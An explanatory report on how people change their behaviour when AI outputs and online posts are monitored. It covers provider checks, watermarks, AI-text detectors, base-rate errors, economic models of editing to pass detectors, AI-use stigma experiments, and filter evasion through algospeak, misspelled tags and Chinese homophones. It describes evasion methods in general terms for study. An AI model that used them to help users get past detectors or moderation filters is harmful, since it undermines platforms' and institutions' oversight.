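# How users change their behaviour to avoid monitoring of AI outputs

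## What is monitored when people use AI, and what counts as evading it?

Companies that offer AI systems check how people use them, as do many of the places where the results end up, such as social networks, schools, scientific journals and workplaces. Monitoring means any systematic check on AI use or outputs, and a monitor is the software or person that makes the check and raises a flag. People who know about or suspect a check often change what they do. Some stop, while others carry on and hide it, or move the work to a tool that nobody watches. Which of these they do matters because a monitor that works well on unsuspecting users may work badly on users who have read about it.

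### Three places where checks happen

Checks happen at the AI service, in the output itself, and where people submit or post the output. In one hypothetical case, a student asks Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for an essay and hands it in at her university. In another, someone asks OpenAI's ChatGPT for a picture of a flooded high street and posts it on a social network.

The provider of an AI service has the prompt, the response, any uploaded files and the account behind them. OpenAI runs automated tools over the prompts, answers and uploads in ChatGPT and its image generator. If content looks harmful, the company usually warns the user or blocks the answer. It may also stop the user from sharing the chat, and in rare cases it bans the account. The image of a flooded street will pass such checks. The student's essay very likely will too, because the request looks like any other request for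 writing help and Anthropic cannot see what the student's university allows.

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), some risks only show up as a pattern within a long conversation or across several conversations, so its automated systems check behaviour as well as content. The tools include classifiers (models that sort content into categories), blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known forbidden files. Trained staff then assess flagged conversations in context. If they find a serious violation, the company may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

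When the student copies the essay out of the chat window, the watermark goes with it, but Anthropic's logs don't. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes the watermark as a hidden pattern in word choice that only someone with the company's key can read. The pattern indicates that the text is probably Claude's but contains no information about the user. *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) points out that a provider could instead give each account its own key, so that the detector would also reveal which account produced a text.

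Much of this marking comes from European law. Since 2 August 2026 the EU has required providers to mark AI-generated content, and a voluntary code of practice from June sets out how. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) explains that the code also asks people who publish the content to put visible labels on deepfakes and on AI text about matters of public interest. Anthropic marks text worldwide. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, reported that OpenAI started in October with eligible EU users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex.

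OpenAI attaches provenance metadata (a signed record of which tool made the file) to the picture and embeds an invisible watermark in the image itself. Both can be lost by accident, since converting a file may strip the metadata and cropping or compression may weaken the watermark, so a missing mark proves very little. Marks can also mislead when they are present. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) noted that a press office that uses Claude only to tidy or translate its own staff's writing could end up with an AI signature on the release. Anthropic expects light proofreading to leave too few of Claude's words to register, but a translation does carry the watermark because Claude chooses every word.

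Someone also has to check for the mark. Anyone can upload a picture to OpenAI's public verification page, but Claude's text detector is still in private preview. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists who may apply for access, including regulators, news media and educational organisations, so the student's university could have applied but may not have.

It is more likely to have a detector, software that estimates from the text alone whether AI produced it. A detector has no key and relies on phrasing and other statistical patterns typical of AI prose. Many universities no longer favour detectors. Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026), from a working group at the Canadian university, recommends that instructors avoid them. It lists Waterloo, Vanderbilt and Washington State among the universities that have dropped the detector sold by Turnitin, a company best known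 for plagiarism software.

Rules on AI use vary widely depending on where the output is submitted. The University of Sydney allows AI in certain assessments, according to *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025), so the same essay could be acceptable for one assignment and misconduct for another. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in scientific publishing, reports that 78 of the top 100 medical journals gave guidance on AI in 2024, ranging from prohibition to limited permission. Employers also set rules about which tools staff may use and what they may put into them.

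The social network's filters check the picture for forbidden content, whether or not AI made it. The network can also read the picture's provenance record if it has survived. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) presents the shared metadata standard as a way for platforms to read that record and pass it on, but acknowledges that uploads and downloads can remove it.

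So no one has all the information. Anthropic knows which account was used but not what the assignment was. The watermark indicates that Claude probably helped produce the text, but it cannot distinguish an essay Claude wrote from one it heavily edited. The university knows the student and the rule but has to guess how she worked.

### Evasion, deterrence, displacement and side effects

An adaptation is any change in behaviour that comes from knowing or believing that a check exists. Suppose the student hears that her university runs a detector. If she stops using Claude and writes the essay herself, that is deterrence. If she keeps Claude's essay and rewords it to get it past the detector, that is evasion, because she continues the behaviour and hides it from the check.

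Displacement means the behaviour moves to a place, tool or account that is checked less. Information Age reported that, after Anthropic announced its watermark, analysts at the research firm Gartner predicted that the new transparency requirements may increase workers' use of "shadow AI", tools their employer has not approved. This forecast illustrates displacement but is not evidence that it has happened.

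Monitoring can also harm people who are not evading it. Bergin describes a nursing student whom Australian Catholic University accused of using AI on an assignment. The university took six months to clear her. In the meantime it marked her transcript "results withheld", which she believes is part of why she did not get a graduate position. The university said it dismissed around a quarter of all misconduct referrals in 2024 after investigating them.

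Under a useful rule from Wang and colleagues, a change counts as evasion only if it responds to a control. A student who rewords a stiff paragraph because it reads badly is editing, even if the new version gets past a detector. Similarly, someone who sends a friend a screenshot of the flooded street loses the metadata but isn't evading a control. The rule is hard to apply because the finished text looks the same whatever the writer's reason for changing it.

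People who avoid monitoring also have very different aims. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, a temporary chat stays out of the user's history and out of model training, although the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Someone who shares a laptop with her family might use a temporary chat to ask about a worrying symptom. She wants privacy from her relatives and has no monitor to evade.

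An employee whose firm forbids staff to paste client documents into chatbots might do so in a temporary chat to hide it. This may not work, because eligible business customers can retrieve temporary chats for 30 days through a compliance tool. A man who wants help planning an attack might also use a temporary chat. That hides the conversation from anyone who picks up his phone, but OpenAI's safety features stay on.

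A count of temporary chats would group all of these people together without showing how many of them a provider should worry about. A response that suits the attacker, such as a ban or perhaps a call to the police, would be absurd for the woman with the symptom.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Serious misuse is rare, which strongly affects how likely a flagged case is to be a real violation. Recall and the false positive rate describe a monitor's accuracy. Recall is the share of real violations it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent cases it flags.

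Suppose 100 of a service's 1,000,000 accounts misuse it, and a monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The monitor flags 90 of the misusers and about 1,000 of the 999,900 innocent accounts, so only about 8% of its roughly 1,090 flags are correct.

This happens because of the base rate, the share of all cases that are real violations, which here is 1 in 10,000. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

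share of flags that are right = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If the base rate rises to 1 in 100 and the monitor is unchanged, it flags 9,000 misusers and 990 innocent accounts, so about 90% of its flags are correct.

Schools have the same problem and usually do not know their base rate. Mount Royal University cites a calculation from *Heads we win, tails you lose* (Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026) for a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The chance that a flagged paper is AI-generated ranges from below 50% to above 95%, depending on how many students use AI. By the formula above, it is below 50% if fewer than about 1.1% of the papers are AI-generated and above 95% if more than about 17% are. An instructor cannot tell from one flagged essay which of these cases applies.

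This is a good reason to have a person review a flag before anyone acts on it, and to allow appeals afterwards. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against bans and reported 42,000 overturned bans, roughly one for every ten appeals. This ratio is not a false positive rate, because most banned users did not appeal, and some of them may have been innocent people who went elsewhere.

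### What a fall in flags can mean

Suppose the monitor in the example has been catching 90 misusers a month, and that the number falls to 45 after the company publicly announces the monitor. Misuse may have halved, but several quite different explanations would also fit that drop.

| What happened | Misusers still on the service | Recall | Misusers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 100 | 90% | 90 |
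| Half of them give up (deterrence) | 50 | 90% | 45 |
| Half of them move to another tool (displacement) | 50 | 90% | 45 |
| All of them stay and hide better (evasion) | 100 | 45% | 45 |
| A new AI model writes in a way the monitor reads less well | 100 | 45% | 45 |

The number of false flags stays at about 1,000 in each of these cases. If the cause is evasion, innocent users are wrongly flagged about as often as before, but the monitor does half as much good.

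The last row covers changes in the count that involve no adaptation by users. Detectors perform differently on different AI models, as Wang and colleagues note, so a new release can change the count even if users behave as before. A change in the monitor's settings can have the same effect. The same survey describes an audit of 969 position papers submitted in 2026 to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. When the detector scored whole documents, 28.2% of the papers got the maximum AI score. When it scored the same unchanged text in 100-word windows, the high-confidence share was 12.7%.

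Increases are also hard to interpret. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, compared with 690,000 in the same months of the previous year, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). The two totals may not count the same thing, because the newer one comes with a longer list of rules that can lead to a ban, including the one on which regions the company serves. The sixteenfold increase therefore may not reflect an equal rise in misuse or enforcement.

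For *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran a detector over 29,544 reviewer comments submitted to ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research from 2021 through 2024. In the last quarter of 2023, after the journals had prohibited AI in peer review, detections fell from 46 to 34, then started climbing again. (The abstract reports a drop of more than 50%, but its counts give 26%.) Some reviewers may have obeyed the ban for a few months. Others may have reworded what the AI gave them, or switched to a model that the detector handled badly. Reviewers' behaviour may also not have changed at all, since two counts of this size can easily differ by nine or ten through chance, and these differed by twelve.

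Evanko and Di Natale could measure the detector's false positives because they had thousands of reviews from before the release of ChatGPT. It wrongly flagged 4 out of 12,908. Recall, the share of AI-written reviews that the detector catches, is much harder to measure. Comparing it before and after the ban would require knowing which reviews AI had written, and after the ban reviewers who had used AI had a strong reason not to admit it.

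## How does a check on AI use change what people choose to do?

People who know what a check measures can often change only that and leave everything else the same. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that wants pupils who will do well. Children from homes with many books tend to succeed, so the school could count the books in each home. But books are cheap, and parents who hear about the rule can fill an attic with books nobody reads.

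Strategic classification treats this as a game with two moves. A school publishes its admission rule, then each family decides whether to change what the rule measures. A family does so only if the change costs less than a place is worth. Suppose a place is worth £500 to a family and a book costs £10. The family will buy at most 49 books, because the fiftieth would use up the whole gain. If the school wants families who already had at least 100 books, it can ask for 149. A family with 100 then buys 49 more and gets in, while a family with 99 buys none. The school admits the families it wanted, but some of them have spent up to £490 on books they didn't want.

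Hardt and colleagues prove that the school can efficiently compute a nearly optimal rule if the cost of a change is a price for the end point minus a price for the starting point, as it is with books. For arbitrary costs the problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method. They also tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer who wants to spread a malicious link can't remove it without defeating the purpose of the message, so the link is a good thing to check for. Their classifier beat a standard one even when there was only a small amount of gaming.

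Someone who writes with AI has a choice that the parents in this example lack. She can disguise the text, and she can also decide how much of it the AI writes.

### A model of delegating and editing

Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026) model both choices together in *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude). In their model, a text has several features, and the detector measures only one, such as the number of phrases typical of AI. It flags any text in which that feature is above a threshold, *ν*.

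The writer first picks *α*, the share of the work she gives to the AI. At 0 she produces her own text, *h*, and at 1 she gets the AI's text, *ℓ*. Anything in between gives a blend, *m* = *αℓ* + (1 − *α*)*h*. The AI's text always has more of the detected feature than hers. She can then edit the blend into a final text, *z*, with less of that feature. She makes both choices together so as to get the highest utility:

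*U* = *Q*(*z*) − *β* · 1[*z*₁ > *ν*] − *γ*(1 − *α*) − *C*(*m*, *z*)

*Q* is the quality of the final text. *β* is the penalty for a flag, and the bracket after it equals 1 if the detected feature *z*₁ is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. *γ* is the extra effort of doing all the work herself, and *C* is the effort of editing. The model assumes that editing always takes more effort than the added quality is worth, so nobody edits unless there is a detector to get past.

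Jagadeesan and colleagues find that a detector never increases the feature it measures in anyone's writing, and reduces it in some people's. They also look for this pattern in the wording of scientific abstracts. But a school or a journal usually cares about how much people use AI, or about how good the work is. The researchers prove that a detector can lead some writers to use AI more, however severe the penalty, and that it can lower the quality of the work even when the phrases it targets are bad writing.

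### How a detector can push someone towards AI

For example, a student could use Claude for an essay but prefers to write it herself. Her text contains one stock phrase of the kind the detector counts, and Claude's contains three. Each phrase lowers quality by 1, but Claude's better arguments add 1.8. For simplicity, we assume that writing the essay herself takes no extra effort (*γ* = 0).

Without a detector, her own text is worth −1 and Claude's is worth −3 + 1.8 = −1.2, so she writes it herself. The university then introduces a detector that flags any stock phrase, with a penalty of 2. Removing every stock phrase subtracts 1.5 from the value of her own text and 3.2 from the value of Claude's.

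| Choice | Quality | Editing cost | Penalty | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector, own text | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| No detector, AI text | −1.2 | 0 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Detector, own text, unedited | −1 | 0 | 2 | −3 |
| Detector, AI text, unedited | −1.2 | 0 | 2 | −3.2 |
| Detector, own text, edited | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Detector, AI text, edited | 1.8 | 3.2 | 0 | −1.4 |

Her best option is now to edit Claude's text or, depending on how much effort editing takes, possibly to combine it with her own writing. She won't go back to using no AI, because that is worth less to her than using only AI.

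The two extra phrases in Claude's text explain the switch. Without the detector, they lower the quality by 2, which is more than the 1.8 she gains from better arguments. With the detector, she has to clean up either text, and the extra phrases add only 1.7 to her total loss, so the 1.8 gain is now enough for her to choose Claude's text.

The general condition in the paper has the same form. Let *V*(*x*) be the most a writer can get out of the detected feature if her text starts at level *x* and she edits it enough to pass. Some writer will use AI more under a sufficiently large penalty if there are two levels above the threshold, a lower one *l* and a higher one *u*, for which

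*V*(*u*) − *V*(*l*) > *Q*₁′(*l*) · (*u* − *l*).

*Q*₁′(*l*) is the rate at which quality changes with the feature at the lower level. In the student's case, the left side is −3.2 − (−1.5) = −1.7 and the right side is −1 × 2 = −2, so the condition holds. Jagadeesan and colleagues also give a necessary condition, whose right side is the actual difference in quality between the two levels. When quality falls in a straight line, as it does here, the two conditions are identical.

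A harsher penalty doesn't help, because it makes the two unedited texts worse options and she wasn't going to hand in either. If the penalty were below 0.4, she would write her own essay, but only because she would rather take the penalty than edit.

The detector has improved the essay from −1 to 1.8 but left the student 0.4 worse off. The university has achieved the opposite of its aim if it wanted students to write for themselves.

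A check can also lower quality. Suppose another student gets 2.5 of extra quality from Claude, so that the AI text is worth −0.5 and he uses it for the whole essay. His university's detector flags texts with more than two stock phrases, and he can't get past it by editing. He can still pass by writing half the essay himself, which reduces the stock phrases to two but lowers the quality from −0.5 to −2 + 1.25 = −0.75.

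### When a detector cannot raise AI use

The most important case is a detector that editing cannot defeat. People can avoid it only by using less AI, so nobody has a reason to use more. It can still be a bad detector if it flags people's own writing. The first student, for example, would go on writing her own essay, but the detector would flag it every time and leave her at −3.

In a second case, the detector looks for something good, such as polish. The more writers use AI, the more polish they have to remove for the text to pass. This kind of detector therefore cannot lead them to use more AI, but they may make their work worse by adding mistakes on purpose.

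The last case concerns a condition on the cost of editing, ∂²*C*₁/∂*z*₁∂*z*₁′ ≤ 0, where *z*₁ is the level of the feature before editing and *z*₁′ the level after. Roughly, removing one more phrase must not get easier because the text started with more of them. The student's costs break this rule, since removing the first phrase costs her 1.5 and removing the other two in Claude's text costs only 1.7 in total. That could happen if most of the work is reading the essay through, which takes about as long for one phrase as for three. If every phrase cost 1.5 to remove, cleaning Claude's text would cost 4.5 and leave her with −2.7, so she would write her own.

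The model also implies that writers don't change their behaviour if their text would have passed anyway. The first student moves to AI because the check wrongly flags her own writing. If the university allowed one stock phrase, she would carry on as before.

### How much the result depends on its assumptions

Jagadeesan and colleagues show that writers like the first student can exist, but do not estimate how many there are. Her decision depends on a margin of 0.1.

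The model assumes that the effort of editing a text depends only on how much of the feature it contains, whoever wrote it. People may well find their own prose quicker to fix, because they know what they meant. If the student could clean up her own text for 1.3 instead of 1.5, writing it herself would be worth −1.3 and she would keep doing so. If AI text were easier to clean up, more people would switch to AI.

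The model also treats the features as separable, so removing a stock phrase does not affect the argument around it, though it might in a real essay. If editing removed more than 0.1 of the extra quality of Claude's text, the student would again prefer her own.

Finally, writers in the model know exactly where the threshold is. Real students rarely do, and although the theorems don't cover that case, the example can be extended to it. Suppose the student thinks there is a chance *q* that the detector will flag her unedited essay. Handing it in is then worth −1 − 2*q*, which is better than handing in the edited AI text as long as *q* is below 20%. So a secret threshold can keep her writing her own essay if she thinks a flag is unlikely. With a penalty of 10, the limit drops to 4%, so a nervous student will edit, and may switch to AI, even when a flag is unlikely.

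A threshold that changes at random has much the same effect. It hinders people who try to score just below the threshold, but a text with no stock phrases passes wherever the threshold is set. Secrecy also tends not to last. Hardt and colleagues point out that details of a classifier may leak, and that outsiders can often work out the rule by watching whom it accepts.

People also adapt to rules they only imagine. In an experiment with 2,370 participants, *AI assessment changes human behavior* found that people presented themselves as slightly more analytical when they thought an AI would assess them rather than a human. The effect was tiny (a correlation of 0.06), and it reversed when the researchers asked participants to write down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotion and intuition. Participants were responding to their own idea of what the AI would favour, so if a provider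 keeps its rule secret, users may adapt to the wrong rule.

### What people do when they cannot hide their AI use

A field experiment comes close to the case in which editing is useless. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 US-based freelancers on Upwork to sort images with AI help. Workers gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and could then switch to it. An HR specialist would assess them, and 30% would get an offer to repeat the job at double pay.

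The specialist saw only how accurate some workers had been. For others, the specialist also saw how often they had changed their answer to match the AI's, and these workers knew this and had no way to disguise it. They also knew that the specialist had been told to judge how accurate they would be on the same task with the same AI, so they had no official reason to avoid switching to the AI's answer.

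Workers switched to the AI's answer less often when switching was visible (26.2% of cases) than when it was private (30.5%). Their final accuracy also fell, from 79.1% to 76.4%. When switching was visible, they spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and they were no better at choosing when to trust the AI.

This fits the model's prediction that a check people can't evade may lower both AI use and the quality of the work. The check also deterred people from using AI when the employer allowed it and, judging by the accuracy figures, should have wanted it. Almog tried to reassure a third group by telling them that the specialist knew all candidates had a strong record on the platform, but this made no difference.

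The workers had reason to worry. Almog later rehired some of them to rate one another, and their pay depended on the accuracy of the person they ended up paired with. On average, they lowered a colleague's rating slightly more for three extra switches to the AI than for one wrong answer.

### Why people hide AI use that is allowed

Other experiments find the same kind of penalty when people merely hear that someone used AI. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four, with 4,439 participants. In the first, described in *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025), 497 people imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary dashboard for a task at work. Those who imagined using AI expected colleagues to think them lazier and less competent, and said they would be less likely to tell anyone.

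In the second experiment, 1,215 people read about employees who had help from AI, from a colleague or from no one. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than the other two groups. In the third, 1,718 people acted as hiring managers and were paid according to how well their chosen candidate did. Managers who didn't use AI tended to pick candidates who didn't use it either, while managers who used it often were more likely to prefer daily users.

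In the last experiment, with 1,006 people, the penalty disappeared when the job was digital and clearly suited to AI, such as sending personalised emails. AI users even seemed slightly better suited to the work. The people who rated or hired AI users in these experiments didn't know them personally, so the results can't show what happens to someone whose colleagues already know she works hard.

*Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) reports that reviewers rated an engineer's competence 9% lower when they believed AI had helped with the code, although everyone saw identical code. The penalty was larger for women and older workers. Patients may react similarly. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people looked at advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They rated doctors who said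 they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. Younger participants reacted more strongly, which is evidence against the idea that the stigma will fade as a new generation takes over.

These experiments mostly compare people who use AI with people who don't. Someone who has already used it must also choose whether to say so. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona studied that choice in *The transparency dilemma* (2025), a set of 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. People who disclosed their AI use were consistently trusted less than people who kept quiet. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that students in the study trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor had graded with AI. Investors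 trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisement disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer who disclosed it 20% less.

It made little difference whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, or how the person worded it. The drop was smaller among evaluators who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it did not disappear.

Schilke and Reimann found the effect again in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026). Their 94 participants read a letter in which a warehouse's managing director dismissed an employee. Those who saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT gave him an average trust score of 2.38, compared with 2.81 among those who saw no mention of AI, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. Because the sample was small, the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. Schilke and Reimann also report another replication of their own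 with the same pattern.

However, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), an experiment with news readers, found that only some kinds of AI disclosure reduced trust, and that readers also wanted more transparency. A short label on a news story is very different from a dismissal letter written by ChatGPT, so both results may be right.

In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, people lost even more trust when someone else exposed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves. The choice to hide it therefore depends on the chance of getting caught. If a "made with AI" label would cost a video maker 20% of her income and the platform catches half of all unlabelled AI videos, she earns more on average by hiding her AI use as long as getting caught would cost her less than 40% of her income.

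*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) builds a fuller model of this choice, in which viewers discount labelled AI content and punish creators whom the platform catches hiding it. The paper finds that a platform benefits from compulsory labels only if AI content is moderately good and moderately cheap to make, and that even then creators as a group earn less.

Saying one did not use AI may not help much either. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026), workers counted emojis in pictures for a bonus of up to £1, some with an AI's answers available. Another 491 people could then give up some of their own money, for no gain, to destroy part of a worker's bonus. On average, they destroyed 36% of the bonus of workers who had relied on the AI for every task.

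These judges saw how many tasks some workers had actually done with AI, but for other workers they saw only the number reported. They punished workers who reported using no AI more than workers whose records showed none, so people who had done all the counting themselves came under suspicion when they had only their word for it. At high levels of use, the judges were instead more lenient towards workers who admitted it than towards those whose records showed it.

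## What happened when social media users learned how posts were filtered?

Social networks were filtering posts automatically years before anyone filtered prompts to chatbots, so they provide the longest record of how people adapt to filtering. Some filters detect particular words or tags. Platforms also sometimes close a whole forum, and its members have to meet elsewhere.

### Misspelled tags on Instagram

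In 2012 Instagram blocked searches for several tags that people used to encourage eating disorders, and put a warning in front of others. *#thyghgapp* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) studied 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and looked for altered spellings of 17 restricted tags. It found about 40 per tag on average, and the spellings grew more complex over time.

Posts with altered tags got 15% to 30% more likes and comments than posts with the original tags. Georgia Tech's summary of the study, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), reports that self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide also came up more often in these posts than in the wider community of people with eating disorders.

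These comparisons can't prove the claim in the summary's full title that banning words "makes it worse". People who learn a new spelling are probably more committed than those who give up, so the altered tags may contain the most severe posts without having caused anyone to write them.

*#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (2017), a later study of more than two million Instagram posts, found that newcomers drove the changes in spelling. People who adopted spellings further from the original stayed active for longer, and posts with those spellings got more likes. The spellings may therefore have become a way to show membership of the group as well as to evade blocks. Evasion alone doesn't explain why people kept changing them, unless Instagram kept blocking the new versions, because changing one letter is enough to get past a block on an exact tag.

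The Georgia Tech team suggested leaving the tags searchable but showing links to organisations that offer help. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) shows that TikTok sends people who search for a common pro-anorexia tag to mental health resources, but also blocks the tag. Users alter tags on TikTok too. The most frequent altered tag in the study's list, a misspelling of one about recovery, appeared 138 times, half of them alongside the ordinary tag #recovery. Some of the people who used it may have been getting better and worried about the filter, while others may have used recovery as a cover, and blocking the misspelling would affect both groups.

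### Coded words on TikTok

Some social media users turned to "algospeak", altering or replacing words so that a platform's software won't recognise them, such as "le$bean" for "lesbian". Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023), in *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*, interviewed 19 TikTok creators about it. The creators tried to predict how the algorithm would classify a video, then chose words it would miss but their audience could still find. Most thought the moderation they were avoiding was unjustified. They complained that it ignored context, seemed random, made mistakes and was biased against marginalised groups.

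Some of the filters certainly exist. Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, show a TikTok search for "pornstar" that returns no results. For other words, the evidence shows only that users suspect a filter. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) reports that some users worry that TikTok may censor videos containing the words "lesbian" or "dead".

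A creator whose video gets few views can't easily tell whether a filter hid it or people weren't interested. If she writes "le$bean" instead of "lesbian" in the next one and it does better, she will probably keep the spelling. Like the people who tried to seem more analytical to an AI assessor, she may be adapting to a rule that doesn't exist, and disguising a subject the platform allows.

Real filters also change. "The platform learns", said Daniel Klug, one of the interviewers, in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, so people move to new codes, images or gestures. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes the same cycle. Platforms ban terms, users replace them, and some then switch to pictures and sounds that a text filter can't detect. The pictures change with fashion, so a filter trained on videos from a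 few years ago will miss some current ones.

It is hard to say how common coded language is. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) examined 1,755 potentially harmful videos that two Chinese apps, Douyin and Kwai, recommended to teenagers in their feeds. At least 11% had coded terms in their titles, captions, on-screen text or speech. The true share could be higher, because the researchers could count only the codes they recognised. But many of the other videos may have reached teenagers undisguised, and better decoding would not have stopped those.

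### Sound-alike words under Chinese censorship

Many Chinese words sound alike, so writers can replace a censored word with different characters that readers will recognise by sound. In *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo* (2015), Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert took posts that censors had removed from the social network Weibo and republished them with sound-alike words. The new versions stayed up about three times as long as the originals, and most readers in a separate test understood 99% of them. The researchers estimated that dealing with such substitutions would take Weibo an extra 15 hours of human work a day for each censored word.

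The censors still removed posts, but later and with more effort. Since people on the network mostly read new posts, a delay may give a post enough time to be read.

Software can reverse some of these substitutions. *Breaking the Cloak!* (2025) uses a map of characters that sound alike and a list of toxic words to find possible disguised insults. A language model then checks whether the toxic reading fits the sentence better than the literal one. Ordinary spelling correction is less suited to this because it is designed for accidental mistakes.

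### The cost of being understood

A coded post has to get past the filter and still make sense to readers. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, express this as a choice of how heavily to disguise a message. If *d* is the amount of disguise, *U*(*d*) the share of readers who understand the message and *D*(*d*) the chance that the filter catches it, the writer picks the *d* that gives the highest value of

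*U*(*d*) · (1 − *D*(*d*)).

Suppose everyone understands a plain post but the filter removes it 90% of the time, so on average it reaches 10% of its possible audience. With a light disguise, 80% of readers understand the post and the filter removes it 40% of the time, so it reaches 48%. With a heavy disguise, the filter removes it only 5% of the time, but just 20% of readers understand it, so it reaches 19%. The writer will choose the light disguise, which gets her nearly five times the audience of the plain post but less than half the audience she would have without a filter.

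To test the idea, Fillies and colleagues disguised 20 false statements about COVID-19 in seven ways and at five strengths. They asked seven language models to flag the misinformation and, in a separate task, to recover the original words. Detection fell significantly as the disguise grew heavier in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and method, and recovery fell in 33. Simple respellings did little to hide a statement, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, still flagged more than 80% of the statements at the heaviest level of respelling.

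The study used models instead of human readers. A group that shares jokes and slang can probably understand much more heavily coded language than the models could.

### When Reddit closed whole forums

Reddit consists of forums called subreddits. In June 2015 it banned r/fatpeoplehate, which mocked overweight people, and in August it banned the racist r/CoonTown. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) followed 22,211 users of r/fatpeoplehate and 3,347 users of r/CoonTown, and matched each with a similar user from other subreddits that members of the banned ones also visited.

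The researchers measured hate speech by counting words typical of the banned forums. They used a short list of words that people mostly used hatefully and a longer, software-generated list that also included words with innocent uses. The table shows falls relative to the matched users.

| Forum | Members who stopped posting on Reddit | Matched users who stopped | Fall in hate words, short list | Fall, longer list |
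|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/fatpeoplehate | 21.2% | 10.5% | 91% | 82% |
| r/CoonTown | 19.3% | 15.7% | 81% | 59% |

Many users who stayed on Reddit moved to other subreddits. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found 1,201 subreddits where former r/fatpeoplehate users had at least doubled their posting, and 275 where former r/CoonTown users had. Hate speech did not rise significantly in either set of subreddits, among newcomers or existing users. Some people set up copies of the banned forums, but Reddit closed them or they died out within weeks.

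Before its own ban, though, r/CoonTown had benefited when Reddit banned other forums in June. The Southern Poverty Law Center (2015), a US group that tracks hate movements, reported that the forum gained 2,090 new subscribers on the day of those bans and 2,183 the next day, compared with rarely more than 100 a day in the weeks before. Some joined to show support because they expected it to be banned next.

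The large falls in hate words may overstate how much users changed their behaviour. Chandrasekharan and colleagues drew up their word lists from posts written before the bans, so they couldn't count any code words that users invented afterwards. The "before" figure also included posts inside the banned forums, so some of the fall would have happened even if nobody had changed how they wrote elsewhere.

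Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, avoid this second problem. They studied Reddit's ban of around 2,000 subreddits in June 2020, which left the users' accounts open, and counted only comments outside the banned forums. Affected users wrote about 20% fewer slurs in those comments. The fall also held when they were compared with other people in the same discussion, so it wasn't just because they had moved to politer forums. The most active users of the banned forums wrote 10% more comments elsewhere on Reddit, and Di Lizia and Shevchenko found no sign that anyone had successfully recreated the forums on the site. The 20% fall is much smaller than 80% or 90%, but it is better evidence that people changed their behaviour.

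*The Great Ban* (2024) followed 17,000 users affected by the same bans and found that those who stayed became 6.6% less toxic on average, but 5% of users increased their toxicity by more than 70%. A follow-up, *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024), found that toxicity fell by 4.1% on average and that only 16% of users became both more toxic and more active.

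Both studies report that 15.6% of the affected users left Reddit. Some of them may have left even without the bans, since between 10% and 16% of the matched users also stopped posting in 2015.

### Communities that moved to their own websites

A platform can look cleaner because its worst users have moved elsewhere. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found 1,536 r/fatpeoplehate usernames on Voat, a rival site where a forum of the same name continued.

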